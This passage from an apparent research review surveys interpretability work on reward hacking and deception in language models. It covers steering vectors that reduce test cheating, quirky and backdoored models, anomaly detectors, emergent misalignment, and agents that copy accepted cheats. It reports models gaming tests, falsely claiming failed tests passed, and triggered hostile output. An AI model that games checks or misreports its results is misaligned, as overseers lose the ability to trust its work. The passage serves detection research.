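Here *h* is the activity, *v* is the direction, *p* is the amount of activity along it and *τ* is the threshold. With a threshold of 3, the cap reduces a *p* of 5 to 3 and leaves a *p* of 1 unchanged. Capping cut cheating to 3% or less without significantly reducing problem-solving. Adding a different vector, trained to make honest statements more likely, cut cheating to zero, and the model then solved 82% of the original tasks.

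The solver evidently does not depend on whatever these interventions suppressed, which counts against a single route that needs both parts. But the trained vector may have pushed the model towards honesty without removing any route to cheating. Adding written principles against reward hacking to the prompt also reduced cheating to 2%. The direction also affects behaviour outside coding. When Meek and colleagues steered the model towards cheating while it wrote short stories, its characters lied more often. The direction therefore looks more like a gate, or a general disposition, than a procedure for fooling tests.

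An intervention can also stop cheating for the wrong reason. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, derived a direction from 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of which involved cheating. They subtracted this "task badness" direction from Qwen3.6-27B's activity while the model worked on an impossible coding task:

| Strength of the subtraction | Runs that cheated | Replies that pointed out the contradictory tests, in runs without cheating |
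|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

Without steering, the model cheated in 97% of runs. The strongest subtraction reduced cheating the most, but in 13 of 20 runs at that strength the model repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even right after a message that they had failed. The weakest subtraction in the table is better evidence of what the direction does, because the model still recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy. It kept trying honest fixes for longer, so the direction seems to affect when the model stops trying them. That could be true whether or not cheating has its own route.

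In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tracked how cheating developed in a coding model. They rewarded the model for passing an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes, and separately scored its programs on complete tests. Its pass rate rose to 86% on the incomplete tests, but on the complete tests it peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%. They also ablated directions linked to judging correctness, predicting the checker's verdict and finding exploits. This reduced cheating and left coding accuracy largely intact.

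The researchers also changed the reward during training. Rewarding the model based on the complete tests suppressed its cheating, but the cheating quickly returned when they restored the flawed reward. This suggests that the model had kept much of what it needed to cheat. To confirm this, we would need to know how quickly a similar model with no history of cheating learns to cheat under the flawed reward.

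These interventions targeted cheating rather than the ability to solve problems. To tell whether the two routes are independent or the checker route builds on the solver, researchers would also need to ablate the solver alone and both routes together.

### Quirky models

Researchers can plant a misbehaviour in a model so that they know in advance which inputs should produce it. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The training answer was correct if the prompt contained the name Alice, but followed a systematic mistake if it contained Bob. In one task, the answer for Bob was "true" only if the first digit of the stated sum was one too high, as in "27 + 41 = 78".

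Probes trained on Alice's prompts could often read the correct answer from the model's activity on Bob's prompts, especially in the middle layers. On questions harder than those in the probes' training data, the best kind of probe closed 75% of the gap between a probe for Bob's answers (average AUC 0.53) and a probe for the truth (0.87), reaching about 0.79. The model therefore still carried information about the truth when Bob's rule governed its output. As with other probes, this doesn't establish that a complete truthful route was running.

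### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag outputs that a model produced in an unusual way, without knowing in advance what that way might be. A detector first records the model's activity on a trusted set of inputs, where the model works normally. It then measures how unusual the activity on a new input is, often by the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

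where *x* is the new activity, *μ* is the trusted average and *Σ* describes how the trusted activity varies. The formula counts a departure relative to the normal variation. If two uncorrelated measurements normally vary by 1 and by 10, a departure of 3 on the first is more unusual than a departure of 10 on the second.

Mallen and colleagues used a detector of this kind to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95. However, every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so the detector could have succeeded just by registering a different name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for each role. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with 12 new names for each role. With the varied names, detection improved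 on only one task and got much worse on many. These are the average AUCs over all the detectors on some of the tasks:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked well for every task and model. Some of the low scores outside this table are uninformative because Llama had not learned to answer differently for the two roles, though it had for populations and sentiment. The population task is flawed in a different way, because the correct answer was "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones, so the detectors also had to handle this reversal.

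The detectors did about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer as when they would disagree, so they were not just detecting wrong answers. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.83 when the answers would match and 0.79 when they would differ. The detectors may have detected that the model was applying another rule, which is what we want to know, or only that the prompt contained a Bob-like name. One way to find out would be to fine-tune a model with a third group of names whose answers follow Alice's rule. If the detectors flagged those prompts too, they would be responding to the names and not to the rule the model was applying.

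### Comparing how outputs depend on the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid comparing activity. Their method builds on influence functions, which measure how a model's behaviour on one example is related to its behaviour on another through the weights they share. The researchers make many slightly altered copies of the model and record how the loss on each example changes from copy to copy. If two examples use the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The score for a new input *x* is its average correlation with the trusted examples:

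$$\text{score}(x) = \operatorname*{average}_{i}\; \text{Corr}\left[\ell(z_i),\; \ell(x, \hat{y})\right]$$

Here *ℓ* is the loss, *z*ᵢ is a trusted example and *ŷ* is the model's own output for *x*, used because the correct output may be unknown. A low score indicates an anomaly.

Suppose the loss on a trusted example changes by 3, −1, 2 and −4 units in four altered copies of the model. If the loss on a normal input changes by 2, −1, 3 and −4 in the same copies, the two sets of changes have a correlation of 0.97. The loss on an input that triggers a planted mechanism might change by 1, 2, −2 and −1, which has a correlation of only 0.06 with the changes for the trusted example.

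The planted behaviours were mainly backdoors, in which a hidden trigger makes the model give a response chosen by the attacker. In image classifiers, the method achieved an average defence score of 0.93 across seven kinds of attack and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. The defence score is

$$\frac{(\text{fall in attack success}) - (\text{loss of normal accuracy}) + 1}{2}$$

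so a defence that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and costs 4 percentage points of accuracy also gets 0.93. Doing nothing gets 0.5. The advantage was smaller when only 0.1% of the training images carried the trigger, with 0.63 against 0.59.

In language models, the trigger led to a hostile sentence instead of a helpful answer:

| Planted behaviour | Best activity-based detector (AUC) | Influence-based detector (AUC) |
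|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt, early in fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| The same tag, after more fine-tuning | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 0.76 | 0.98 |

Keenan and colleagues suggest that a backdoor must use weight directions that hardly affect the loss on trusted data, because otherwise it would disturb normal answers. Memorised passages similarly depended on directions of low average curvature.

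These scores are much better than those of the 2025 detectors, but the task may also be easier. The method computes the loss on the model's own output, and a hostile sentence differs greatly from a helpful answer, so the low correlation could partly reflect the different text. Quirky models are a stricter test, because Alice and Bob can give the same one-word answer for different reasons. In an additional experiment, the method separated their responses both by the answer and by the rule behind it.

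A detector for the coding model would also need a trusted set of programs that the model wrote by solving the problem. Programs that merely passed the checker would not be enough, because some might contain special cases, which the detector would then treat as normal. Keenan and colleagues found that detection declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger. If cheating is common, though, it may not be an anomaly.

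### Emergent misalignment

Researchers train backdoored and quirky models directly on the misbehaviour they later look for. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. The training data fit at least two solutions. A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money or on any subject. Researchers can't tell these solutions apart using the training examples, as with CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so they have to ask the model about other subjects.

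Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues argue that training finds the broad solution more easily because it is more efficient and more stable. As in the theory of circuit efficiency, an efficient solution achieves a given effect with smaller weights or, in fine-tuning, smaller changes to them. A stable solution still works after small disturbances to the weights. The narrow solution is plausibly less efficient and less stable, because the model has to recognise the topic as well as change its answer. If the argument is right, a model should learn the narrow solution only when something in training discourages misbehaviour on other topics.

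In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using 29 different schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. They looked for runs that fitted the training data equally well but misbehaved less elsewhere. None of the schedules produced such a run, and the small differences between runs shrank further when the researchers used more evaluation questions.

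This agrees with the argument that the broad solution is easier to find, but all the schedules used the same training data and loss. None of them penalised bad answers on other topics, so the search could easily have missed a narrow solution. Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on highly rated human answers to chemistry questions caused some broad misalignment, although badly rated answers caused more. Some of the effect may therefore come from forgetting earlier safety training rather than learning to be harmful.

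Broad misalignment can also be uneven. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each of 822 evaluation prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activity. Prompts closer to the data led to more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 settings. Changing the format of the training data from advice to code, or the reverse, while keeping its content reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

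Their ablations are more directly relevant to the question of routes. Earlier work had proposed that different misaligned models share a common direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues found similar directions in models trained on medical and financial advice, with a cosine of 0.77, but the cosine between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. They then ablated these directions in a model trained on bad medical advice:

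| Direction ablated | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own | 1.30% |
| From the model trained on insecure code | 15.28% |

The two models therefore did not depend on a common mechanism that the same ablation could remove. Researchers who find a candidate part in one model would have to look for it again in another, even if both started from the same weights. The experiment also does not show whether the model's own direction is a separate route to harmful answers or changes the strength of something the model uses for all its answers.

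Some evidence about how easily misalignment reverses depends on the length of the training answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. As few as 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the model stayed aligned when the risky advice returned. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. The controlled result gives little reason to think that safe training had removed the broad solution. A difference in length could distort the results of other relearning tests in the same way.

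### Agents that cheat after seeing a cheat

An unwanted behaviour can also appear without any further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents impossible tasks from ImpossibleBench. Some agents could open a shared record of their teammates' programs, labelled as accepted or rejected. The main experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna:

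| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Alone, with a working cheat shown as an anonymous snippet | 20% |
| Alone, after a statement that passing code is accepted | 44% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |

Agents given the statement about acceptance had no example to copy, yet they still cheated in 30 of 68 cases, so the model could already devise cheats and needed only a suitable cue. An accepted cheat gives agents both a working method and a sign that the system tolerates it. With the code unchanged, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats, 34% of agents cheated.

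The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Of the fresh agents that received only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. The weights never changed, so the influence must have come from the conversation.

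The agents' programs show whether solving the problem or satisfying the checker governed their behaviour, but not whether the model has a separate route for each. A single procedure that writes whatever the system seems to accept could produce correct code in one context and a cheat in another because the input differs. A model with two routes and a gate that selects between them would behave the same way. To tell these two possibilities apart, researchers would have to run the four conditions on a model whose internals they can change, with and without the accepted cheat in view.

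Vaid used a probe inside one open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to measure whether it represented cheating as permitted. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, the average was 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after the same cheat without labels. The confidence intervals overlap, and a probe cannot show that an internal representation of permission caused the cheating, so the result at best suggests where to look for a gate.

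Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This is good evidence that it behaves honestly under this cue, but a different cue could still lead it to cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Planted and natural misbehaviour

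Researchers can score a detector by planting a behaviour, such as a backdoor, in a model and checking whether the detector finds it. When a detector finds nothing in an ordinary model, it is harder to score, because there may have been nothing to find. But success with planted behaviours may not carry over to ordinary models, because a short fine-tuning run on narrow data can leave unusually clear traces.

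*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including ones with implanted false beliefs, hidden words and emergent misalignment. The traces that fine-tuning left can help researchers work out what it was for. A behaviour that developed during the main training, alongside the model's other abilities, might leave no such trace and might share more components with ordinary behaviour. BERT, for example, used the same heads for both a shortcut (word matching) and an intended feature (grammar).

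*How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that interpretability findings from models in which researchers have planted a behaviour depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. It proposes checking how natural such a model's activity and written reasoning are before drawing conclusions from it. This should help, but a model can look natural on those measures and still be organised differently from one that developed the behaviour on its own.

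Natural cases have the opposite weakness, because researchers did not control what each agent saw. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that used exploits suggested by others on a message board. The agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that read it may have been more likely to cheat anyway. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the researcher chose what each agent saw, but in most of them the researcher had also planted the first cheat.

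The coding models that Beigi and colleagues trained fall between the two. The researchers gave them no examples of cheating to imitate, but built the loopholes and could identify most of the cheats with the complete tests. Models like these would be a good next test for anomaly detectors and for the four ablation conditions. Researchers could also save copies of the models from before the cheating began and check whether the solver part still does the same job afterwards.
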